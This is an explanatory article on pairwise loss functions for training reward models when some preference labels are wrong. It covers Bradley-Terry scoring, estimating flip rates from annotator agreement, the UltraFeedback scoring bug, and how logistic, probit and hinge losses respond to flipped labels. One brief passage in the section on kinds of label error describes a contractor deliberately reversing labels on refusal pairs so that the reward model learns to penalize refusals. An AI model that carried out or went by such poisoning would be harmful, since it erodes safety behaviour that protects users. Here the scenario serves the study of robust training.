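# Pairwise loss functions for training reward models on mislabeled preferences

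## Reward models, preference labels and what a loss function does

A reward model is a model that gives a response a single score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The model can score responses that no judge has seen, and developers use those scores to improve a language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant. In any large set of comparisons, some marks are wrong. The loss function, the formula whose value is reduced during training, partly determines how much harm a wrong mark does.

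The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to train software agents on goals that are hard to write down, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned a score that accounted for their choices, and the agent learned to earn a high score. The backflip required about an hour of human time.

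Language model developers adopted the scheme under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. The judges compare responses because comparing is easier than grading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a judge may be unable to say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate.

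### From pairs to scores

Most reward models are language models with a small extra layer. The network processes the prompt and one response, and the extra layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into a numerical score. The model scores the other response in the pair in a separate pass.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the two numbers to the judge's choice. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 to its share of their combined strength, s₁/(s₁ + s₂). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

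p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98.2%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Because only differences count, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

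### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the response with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first one.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, called the policy in this setting. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the policy near its starting point. Zhao shows that, ideally, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. At β = 1, scoring 4 points above another response multiplies a response's odds against it by about 55.

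Both uses search for responses with high scores, so they also find responses whose scores are high by mistake. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true quality first rises as the search gets stronger, then stalls or falls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much more comparisons help. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true judge, trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. The peak gain in true quality grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by a factor of only 1.4 when the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. Collecting more comparisons is therefore an inefficient way to reduce the effect of a reward model's errors, whatever their source.

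### Margin, loss and slope

The margin, written z, is the reward model's score for the response labeled better minus its score for the other response. It is positive when the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label and negative when it ranks them in the opposite order. Under Bradley-Terry, σ(z) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the label.

A pairwise loss is a function of the margin z, and training minimizes its average over all labeled pairs. The standard choice is the logistic loss, −log σ(z), or equivalently log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Zhao describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences.

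Training lowers the loss in small steps, so a pair's effect on the scores depends on the slope of the loss at that pair's margin, z. For the logistic loss, the slope is −(1 − σ(z)), so each step raises the score of the response labeled better and lowers the other, with a strength of 1 − σ(z). That strength is 0.5 when the scores are tied, 0.018 at z = 4, where the model's ranking already matches the label, and 0.982 at z = −4, where the ranking is reversed. For other losses, such as probit and hinge, the slope varies differently with the margin.

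*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the update to the network's weights into two factors. One is the prediction error 1 − σ(z), which is the size of the loss's slope, and the other grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction error, the updates still grew with distance. Two programs that differ by a single bug have almost the same representation, so such a pair moves the weights little even when the model ranks it wrongly. The same should apply to wrong labels, so at the same margin, a misclick on two very different responses would do more damage than a misclick on two near-copies.

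### Upsets are not errors

If two recipes for the same dish differ in true score by 0.5, Bradley-Terry gives the weaker one a 38% chance of being preferred, and a judge who prefers it has not made a mistake. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula as a special case of a model in which each response has a spread of possible scores. That spread is one way to explain why the weaker response is sometimes preferred.

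Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them favored the response with the lower true score, even though the simulation included no misclicks or misreadings. The number of labels that contradict the better response is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

A label is wrong if it reverses the one a careful judge would have given. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, name typical causes, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, and distinguish these errors from legitimate differences of opinion, which are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Factors such as length, style or a vague prompt played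 a part in over 75% of the disagreements. In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The responses were 356 and 53 words long, and more careful judging would not settle which is right.

Two numbers keep these things apart. The clean preference probability, p, is the chance that a careful judge would prefer the first response. The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that are reversed relative to what that judge would have given. The simulated judge in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) includes both stages among its imperfections: it draws a label from a Bradley-Terry probability, then reverses it with a fixed probability. The chance that the recorded label favors the first response is then

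(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

The original method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip at a constant rate even when one clip is far better. Half of these random answers are right by chance, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. When the true rewards differ by 0.5, flips account for only about 8% of the labels that go against the better response, and the rest reflect the rater's actual judgment. When the rewards differ by 4, flips account for about 74%. A label that goes against the better response is therefore good evidence of a mistake only when the gap is large.

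### Kinds of label error

Uniform flips reverse each pair's label with the same probability. An annotator who misclicks on one pair in twenty, regardless of content, produces them. Researchers also create them on purpose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), for example, swapped labels at random at rates from 0% to 50%.

Some labeling errors run in one direction only. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an annotator who favors responses from GPT-4 over those from the older GPT-3, regardless of quality. If the dataset always lists GPT-4's response first, errors occur only on pairs where the second response is better. As a remedy, they analyze swapping the two positions at random, along with the label, which leaves every margin unchanged and makes the error rate the same in both directions. In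 their worked example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, half of the other 20% have a reversed label, and the error rate after swapping is 10%. The annotator's errors still fall only on pairs where GPT-4 did worse, however, so a reward model that can detect GPT-4's style can learn the bias.

Pair-dependent errors are more likely on some pairs than on others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a familiar example, in which a fluent wrong answer beats a clumsy correct one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) created another by flipping labels according to response length, so that the labels favored shorter responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats pair-dependent errors as typical of preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than plain ones.

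Adversarial errors are labels that someone deliberately reverses on chosen pairs to do damage. For example, a contractor might label honestly except when one response refuses a dangerous request, and reverse the label on every such pair. The reward model could then learn to penalize refusals even if the total flip rate stayed tiny. *Aligning to Illusions* simulated a cruder version by reversing 30% of the labels, targeting either the easiest or the hardest pairs.

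### What one may want from a loss

At a minimum, a learned reward should be rank-preserving, meaning that it puts responses in the same order as the true reward. This is enough for best-of-N selection because the top response is the same under both rewards. For reinforcement learning, Nishimori and colleagues prove that a policy optimized against any rank-preserving reward, under the usual penalty, has a higher expected true reward than the policy it started from. The improvement may be very small, however, and the proof assumes that every pair of possible responses is in the right order. The size of the gaps between scores also matters because the ideal policy depends on e^(r/β), so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty, even though it preserves their order.

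A stricter requirement is that a reward model be calibrated, meaning that its preference probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns 80% to its prediction on each of a thousand pairs, about 800 of those predictions are correct. To check calibration, *WildReward* (2026) fitted a sigmoid on half of its data to convert score differences into confidence, then compared confidence with accuracy on the other half. Someone with calibrated scores can send the doubtful pairs to a human expert and trust the rest. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) aims to match the full distribution of preferences, so when judges split 60–40, the model should give 60% rather than treat the majority's choice as certain. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested fell short of this. Even after training on every individual label, they produced similar margins on pairs that divided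 the annotators and pairs where the annotators agreed.

When some labels are wrong, a reward model can match the recorded labels or the careful judge, but not both. If each label has a 5% chance of being flipped, a response that the careful judge is 98.2% sure is better will be labeled as better 93.4% of the time.

Finally, the loss should limit the damage any single label can do. If its slope is bounded, or shrinks when the model's scores strongly contradict the label, one wrong label has a limited effect on the scores. This also weakens the effect of correct labels in the same way.

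### One pair at z = −4

A user asks for the capital of Australia. One response says Canberra, and the other says Sydney. A partly trained reward model scores them 3 and −1, but the annotator clicks on Sydney by accident. The margin is −1 − 3 = −4, so the model's probability for this label is 1.8% and the logistic loss is 4.02. If the annotator had clicked on Canberra, the margin would have been +4 and the loss 0.018.

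The gradient has magnitude 0.982 for the wrong label and 0.018 for the right one, so it takes about 55 correct labels on this pair to cancel one wrong label. The imbalance grows as the reward model improves, because a well-trained model assigns the lowest probability to the labels that are most plainly wrong.

Suppose instead that the reward model is at an earlier stage of training and has learned to favor long answers. It scores the long Sydney response 3 and the Canberra response −1, and the annotator correctly picks Canberra. The margin is again −4 and the push is again 0.982, but this time the push is the most useful correction in the batch. The loss depends only on z, so any change to its shape that weakens the push in the first case weakens it by the same amount in the second. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how often each case occurs, and therefore on how many of the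 labels are wrong.

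## Estimating how many labels are wrong

A preference dataset records the response each judge picked, but not the one a careful judge would have picked. A developer therefore has to infer the flip rate ε from the labels' disagreement with a second annotator, an expert who checks a small sample, or trained reward models.

### The agreement formula

Suppose two annotators label the same pairs independently, and each reverses the careful judge's label with probability ε. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or when both are wrong, which has probability ε². Adding the two gives

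agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

If A is the agreement rate, solving for the flip rate gives ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2. At 73% agreement, 2A − 1 is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and ε is about 0.16. At 63%, ε is about 0.25. Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% agreement is only 13 percentage points above chance.

If annotators and experts have different error rates, a and b respectively, the formula becomes 2A − 1 = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b). Finding both error rates requires two measurements of agreement. If two experts label the same pairs, their agreement with each other gives b, and their agreement with the annotators then gives a.

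### Published agreement rates

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that labelers comparing summaries agreed with one another 72% of the time and with the researchers 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found similar agreement among the labelers who produced its training data. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often.

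The lowest well-known agreement rate, about 63%, comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced Anthropic's HH dataset. This is the rate at which Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 320 samples, so the assumption of equal error rates is doubtful. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 0.37. If the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, as the researchers in the summarization project did, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be about 0.31. Even if the error rates were equal, sampling error with 320 samples means the flip rate could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30.

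Two later datasets report separate figures for helpfulness and safety: *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models.

| Source | Judges and question | Agreement | ε, if errors are equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers | 72% | 0.17 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training labelers | 72.6% | 0.16 |
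| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Held-out labelers | 77.3% | 0.13 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% | 0.25 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall verdict | 61.65% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 0.19 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% | 0.21 |
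| *RMB* | Students, helpfulness | 70% | 0.18 |
| *RMB* | Students, harmlessness | 86% | 0.08 |

The rows from *Safe RLHF* are a reason for caution about the last column. Asking crowdworkers two narrow questions instead of one broad one raised their agreement by 5 to 7 points. Presumably, at least some of the original disagreement was about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, which is not a labeling error.

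### Why the formula can be wrong in both directions

The formula assumes that careful judges always agree, but they sometimes disagree on close pairs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two careful judges comparing responses whose true scores differ by 0.5 agree only 53% of the time.

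A small change to the formula allows for this. If C is the rate at which two careful judges would agree, then

2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)²(2C − 1).

With C = 100%, this is the original formula. With C = 77%, an observed agreement of 73% implies a flip rate of about 0.04 instead of 0.16. But C is usually unknown. In an extreme case, the simulated judge of Aouad and colleagues made no errors but favored the weaker response in 33.6% of its labels. Two such judges would agree between 55% and 66% of the time, depending on how close the pairs were, and the original formula would give a flip rate between 0.21 and 0.34.

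*HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, also suggests that disagreement comes from close pairs rather than careless annotators. Its annotators had to label at least 9 of 10 easy pairs correctly to take part, yet their agreement on the real pairs averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

Shared biases, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Suppose both annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer on 10% of pairs, and on the rest each errs independently 10% of the time. They agree on about 84% of pairs, so the formula gives a flip rate of about 9%, but 19% of the labels are wrong. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label because they skip the same check. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, because the company did not expect them to check facts very much.

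### Where "20% to 40%" comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20% to 40% of labels are wrong. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats this range and attributes the errors to carelessness, social bias and a lack of professional knowledge. It cites *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiled the range from earlier work.

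The only entry for human labels in that compilation is 19% to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions. This range appears to be the rate at which labelers disagreed with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the original paper, used 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, and reported that they agreed 81% of the time with ties left out and 63% with ties included. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives exactly 19% and 37%. Gao and colleagues instead describe the range as the share of crowd workers' preferences that contradict a ground truth, such as an expert's preference. At 81% agreement, the formula gives a flip rate of about 0.11. It does not apply to the 63%, because with three possible answers random judges agree only a third of the time.

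The entries for reward models have a similar problem. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) reported that its reward model predicted 73.7% of the human choices in the SHP dataset and 65.2% in WebGPT. The compilation lists the remaining 26.3% and 34.8% as noise rates for these datasets, but they are the rates at which the model's predictions differed from the human labels, and both contain errors. The 20% to 40% range reasonably summarizes how often judges disagree, but it is weak evidence about how many labels are wrong.

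### AI judges

AI judges now produce many preference labels. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three student annotators on 400 pairs, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time and with their majority 68.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 was no noisier than a single annotator.

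*Rating Roulette* (2025) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with newer models. Qwen 3 agreed with humans 71.9% of the time, GPT-4 67.1%, DeepSeek-R1 66.8% and Llama 3.1 55.6%, while humans agreed with each other 82.7% of the time. The best model was much closer to the humans on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, scoring 0.426 against their 0.478. AI judges in *RMB* had the easier task of matching verdicts on which three annotators had all agreed. They succeeded between 76% and 98% of the time, depending on the method and on whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

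Double annotation is much less useful when the same AI judge provides both labels. A judge that prefers long answers will prefer them again on the second pass, so agreement between the labels shows that the judge is consistent but is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

### Checking labels with an expert or with reward models

In an expert audit, a careful judge relabels a random sample of pairs, and the share of labels the judge reverses is the estimate. If the true rate is 16%, a sample of 200 pairs gives an estimate within about 5 points, and 1,000 pairs within about 2. The judge should not see the original label, because it could influence the decision. When the MT-Bench labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment, and the labelers were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some had presumably made a mistake, but others may have been persuaded.

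Audits work best on questions whose answers someone can check. On reasoning questions, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave their model fewer ties and more losses than the student annotators did. Agreement figures alone could not have shown which judge was wrong, but an expert then worked out the correct answers, and the resulting shares of wins, ties and losses closely matched the students'.

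A trained reward model can check labels more cheaply, but it makes more mistakes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels. If the model made no errors, about 25% of the labels would be wrong. If it erred on 20% of pairs, independently of the label errors, the figure would be only about 8%. Dropping the pairs on which the model disagreed with the label improved the language models trained on the rest. This supports filtering but does not prove that the dropped labels were wrong, since the model also tends to disagree with labels on pairs whose responses are close in quality.

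Other automated estimates vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, and estimated that 6% of labels are wrong in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH and 48% in SHP. The paper treats each response separately instead of in pairs. A good response labeled "rejected" is likely to look mislabeled without the better response for comparison, which may explain part of the high figures.

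Several reward models together can estimate how strong a preference is, which a single agreement rate cannot do. A developer divides the data into parts, trains each model with a different part left out, and scores every pair with models that were not trained on its label. Models trained elsewhere can also be used. The average margin estimates the strength of the preference for the labeled response, and the spread shows how closely the models agree. With five models, margins that are all near −3 suggest a wrong label, while margins scattered around 0 suggest a close pair.

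Even a unanimous vote against a label doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because a correct label can also have a margin of −3 when a careful judge prefers the response that the models score lower. If the models are calibrated to such a judge, the probability that a label with this margin is wrong is only 51% at a flip rate of 5%, and 79% at a flip rate of 16%. Because the probability depends on the flip rate, an audit is useful even to someone who plans to rely on votes.

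The voters may also share a standard that other judges would reject. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs and found that two general-purpose reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed with 45.2%. If two judges make independent errors about the same preference, and each is right more than half the time, they should agree more than half the time. The safety scorer fell below that, so it was apparently applying a different standard.

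### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, traced some of UltraFeedback's wrong labels to a bug. GPT-4 had rated each response on four aspects and had also written a critique with an overall score. When Argilla sorted the responses by overall score, it found very negative critiques next to the top score of 10. In November 2023, Argilla developer dvsrepo reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023) that the bug had turned scores of 1 or less into high ones such as 10.

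To find the affected responses, a colleague ran the critiques through a program that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 and a negative critique. The program also made mistakes. It rated one critique 99% positive although it was a complaint that the chatbot had "provided no output".

The bug affected about 1,800 cases, or roughly 3% of the prompts. That rate is low compared with those above, but the bug turned some of the worst responses into preferred ones, so it reversed pairs with a wide gap in quality. The errors were also systematic, so a reward model trained on these labels could learn that ignoring the instruction is good, and converting the scores again with the same code would reproduce every error.

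Argilla switched to the average of the four aspect ratings, which changed the preferred response for about half of the prompts. The known bug is far too rare to explain most of these changes. Most occurred because two sets of scores from the same AI judge ranked different responses highest. The damage from the old labels was hard to see in benchmark scores. A chat model trained on the new labels won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for a model trained the same way on the old labels, and did slightly worse on MT-Bench.

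### Do the errors cluster on close pairs?

The most direct test is to sort doubly annotated pairs by their estimated gap in quality, taken from reward models' votes or ratings of preference strength, and calculate agreement in each group. Honest disagreement fades as the gap widens, but errors that are equally likely on every pair remain. With uniform flips at 5%, agreement levels off at about 90% however obvious the better response is. Agreement among the widest-gap pairs therefore gives an estimate of the flip rate ε that honest disagreement barely affects.

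In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. An agreement of 85% corresponds to a flip rate of 0.08, half the rate that the average agreement suggests, although the less proficient labelers may have made more mistakes on easy pairs too. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones, which implies that the rate of uniform flips is close to zero.

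In the summarization data, the majority vote of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler. Independent errors spread evenly over all pairs would have produced about 78% for the majority. If all disagreement had come from pairs on which labelers chose at random, adding labelers would not have raised agreement. The disagreement was evidently not confined to a small set of nearly equal pairs, but it is unclear from the vote whether it came from slips or from mild differences in preference.

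AI judges' inconsistent answers also cluster among close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked models which of two school texts was easier to understand, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter with the widest gaps. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on wide-gap pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs.

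They also simulated judges that each agreed with human choices exactly 60% of the time but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The resulting ranking was worse when more of the errors fell on wide-gap pairs. This is why an average error rate is misleading. If 30% of labels are wrong on the closer half of the pairs and 2% on the other half, the average is 16%, and a developer who assumes 16% everywhere will put too little trust in the wide-gap labels, 98% of which are correct.

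Gao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They trained a language model directly on simulated preferences and found that three kinds of noise did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate. One kind flipped labels uniformly, and the other two made mistakes mainly on close pairs. But none of them concentrated errors on wide-gap pairs the way the UltraFeedback bug did.

### How precise the estimate needs to be

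The same experiments give a rough idea of how precise the estimate needs to be. Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Mistaking 5% for 10% is therefore a much smaller problem than mistaking 35% for 45%. These rates count every label that contradicts the simulated true score, including correctly recorded preferences for the lower-scoring response, so they are closer to the disagreement figures than to ε.

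A developer can use an estimate of ε to decide whether label errors deserve attention and to choose a starting value for losses that need one. Wang and colleagues consider the true rate unobservable in practice and tune ε like any other training setting. One weakness of tuning against ordinary held-out labels is that they contain the same systematic errors as the training data.

An average error rate can't identify which labels are wrong or what kind of error produced them. The kind of error matters because a loss that works well when labels are flipped uniformly at random may not work well when a scoring bug causes the errors. Estimating a separate error rate for every pair is even harder, but it is easier to sort the pairs into five groups by estimated gap and audit 200 from each, or 1,000 in total. This estimates each group's error rate to within about 5 percentage points, and averaging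 those rates, weighted by each group's share of the dataset, gives the overall rate.

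## How logistic, probit and hinge losses respond to a wrong label

The probit and hinge losses are the oldest alternatives to the standard logistic loss. All three are convex, so their slopes never flatten as the margin z falls. A label therefore produces at least as large a gradient with respect to z when the reward model's scores strongly contradict it as when they contradict it slightly.

### Where the three losses come from

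The logistic and probit losses both start from a model of how annotators choose, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In this model, every response has a fixed true score r, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the first response wins with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the probability is Φ(r₁ − r₂), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of x.

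The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the normal version in 1927, 25 years before Bradley and Terry. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, treat the two as the logistic and probit cases of one family of statistical models. Fitting either by maximum likelihood produces the corresponding loss:

- Logistic: log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with slope −σ(−z).
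- Probit: −log Φ(z), with slope −φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the height of the bell curve.
- Hinge: max(0, 1 − z), with slope −1 when z is below 1 and 0 when it is above.

The hinge loss comes from classification and doesn't assume a model of how the judge chooses. Ranking SVM, a method from around 2000 for learning search rankings, applies it to pairs of documents, so a pair adds to the loss unless the preferred document scores at least 1 higher. SLiC-HF applied it to language models in 2023. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, group such methods into one family that needs no separate reward model. A response's score is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability before training. The logistic loss on these scores gives direct preference optimization (DPO), and the hinge loss gives SLiC.

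The logistic loss relies on the assumption that a label favors a response with exactly the probability that people prefer it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, 2024) call this assumption the backbone of many mainstream reward models. Flipped labels violate it on every pair except those on which people are evenly split.

### How hard each loss pushes

The logistic distribution is wider than the standard normal distribution, so a fair comparison requires rescaling one of them. The probit columns below use Φ(z/1.702), which stays within 0.01 of σ(z) at every margin z. Slopes are given as absolute values.

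| Margin z | Logistic loss | Logistic slope | Probit loss | Probit slope | Hinge loss | Hinge slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 4.67 | 1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 2.12 | 0.98 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The logistic and probit losses are hard to tell apart when the score difference is between −2 and 2. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) fitted both models, among others, to students' rankings of one another's work in a class of about 170. No method matched the staff's grades for the poster presentations significantly better than any other.

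The logistic and probit slopes diverge when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label. The logistic slope levels off at 1, while the rescaled probit slope keeps growing, at roughly |z|/2.9, because the tails of the bell curve thin out so quickly. At z = −8, the logistic model gives the label a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and the probit model about 1 in 770,000. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes such a low probability for an observed label, so under the probit loss one misclick moves the scores a long way.

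Probit is therefore the most affected of the three by wrong labels on obvious pairs. Canceling the mistaken Sydney label at z = −4 takes about 55 correct labels under the logistic loss and about 106 under probit. Under the hinge loss, correct labels at z = 4 have no effect, so nothing opposes the wrong label until the gap between the two scores has shrunk to 1.

The logistic, probit and hinge losses are all unbounded. As z, the reward margin in favor of the labeled preference, becomes more negative, the logistic and hinge losses grow roughly in proportion to |z|, and the probit loss grows roughly with its square. The logistic and hinge losses limit the gradient with respect to z from any one label, but this limit does not guarantee that the model ranks responses correctly.

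### Why the order can survive uniform flips

With uniform flips and many labels on the same pair, the share of labels favoring the first response approaches

(1 − 2ε)p + ε.

For a single pair, the average logistic loss is lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) equals this share. If ε is below one half, the share is above one half exactly when p is, so the better response gets the higher score.

The gap between the scores shrinks. At ε = 0.1, a true gap of 4 becomes 2.05, and the resulting gap cannot exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, however large the true gap is. At ε = 0.16, the maximum is 1.66.

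With more than two responses, usually no set of scores fits every pair at once. Take four responses to one prompt, A, B, E and C, with true scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0. At ε = 0.1, the gap that best fits the labels is 1.42 for A and B, and also 1.42 for B and E. For A and E it is 2.05, but the other two gaps add up to 2.83, so training has to compromise between the pairs.

If judges compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each response's expected number of wins under the fitted scores equals its recorded number. Flipped labels bring every win rate closer to one half, but a better response still wins more often in total and so gets a higher score. In the example, A wins 2.59 of its three comparisons on average, B 1.89, E 1.11 and C 0.41. Their fitted scores are 1.57, 0.52, −0.52 and −1.57, which are in the correct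 order with gaps about half their true size. A similar argument shows that the probit loss also preserves the order.

Sun and colleagues prove a related guarantee that does not assume a particular formula for the labels. It covers any annotator who is more accurate on pairs with wider gaps, including one whose labels flip uniformly. But it requires a reward model that agrees with more than 85% of the recorded labels, and at a flip rate of 16%, even a perfect model would agree with at most 84%.

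### When two responses never meet

Chatbot leaderboards come close to comparing every pair. Sun and colleagues cite one that ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of about 200 for each possible pair. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons. The reward model has to rank most responses indirectly, using what it learned from other pairs.

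This can go wrong with the same four responses. Suppose the flip rate is again 0.1, and judges compare A with C, B with E, and E with C arbitrarily many times but never compare A with B.

| Comparison | True gap | Clean preference probability | Share of labels for the better response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 |
| B over E | 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
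| E over C | 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |

Because these comparisons contain no loop, the scores can match all three recorded shares exactly. A scores 2.18 above C, and B scores 2.83 above C because its two smaller gaps add up. The reward model therefore ranks B above A by about 0.65, although A is truly better by 2. More labels on the same three pairs would make this wrong ranking more certain.

Flips compress a wide gap much more than a narrow one. Sun and colleagues derive that the error in the gap is roughly the error in the fitted probability p divided by p(1 − p). This divisor is 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so a small change in the recorded share can erase most of the wide gap. In this example, B overtakes A once the flip rate exceeds about 2.2%, which is lower than most published estimates of label error.

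Without flips, the logistic loss would recover the true gaps of 6 for A over C and 4 for B over C. At ε = 0.1, the rescaled probit loss does slightly worse than logistic, with fitted gaps of 2.16 for A over C and 2.92 for B over C. The hinge loss ranks B above A even when ε is zero. As long as judges sometimes prefer the weaker response, its best gap for any single pair is exactly 1, whether the true gap is 2 or 6, so B finishes 2 above C and A only 1 above.

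Real data could contain the same pattern if a developer paired a strong model's responses only with very poor ones, and a middling model's responses with close competitors. The logistic fit would rank A first again if judges also compared A directly with B about 9 times for every 100 labels on each of the other pairs. Developers therefore have a reason to spread comparisons across models of different strength instead of collecting more labels on easy pairs.

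### Long and Servedio's result

A reward model can also go wrong when its scores depend on too few features. The best-known proof of this kind is in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009), which studies boosting, a family of algorithms that classify items by a weighted vote of simple rules. The result carries over to reward models because a linear reward model is a linear classifier applied to the difference between two responses' features.

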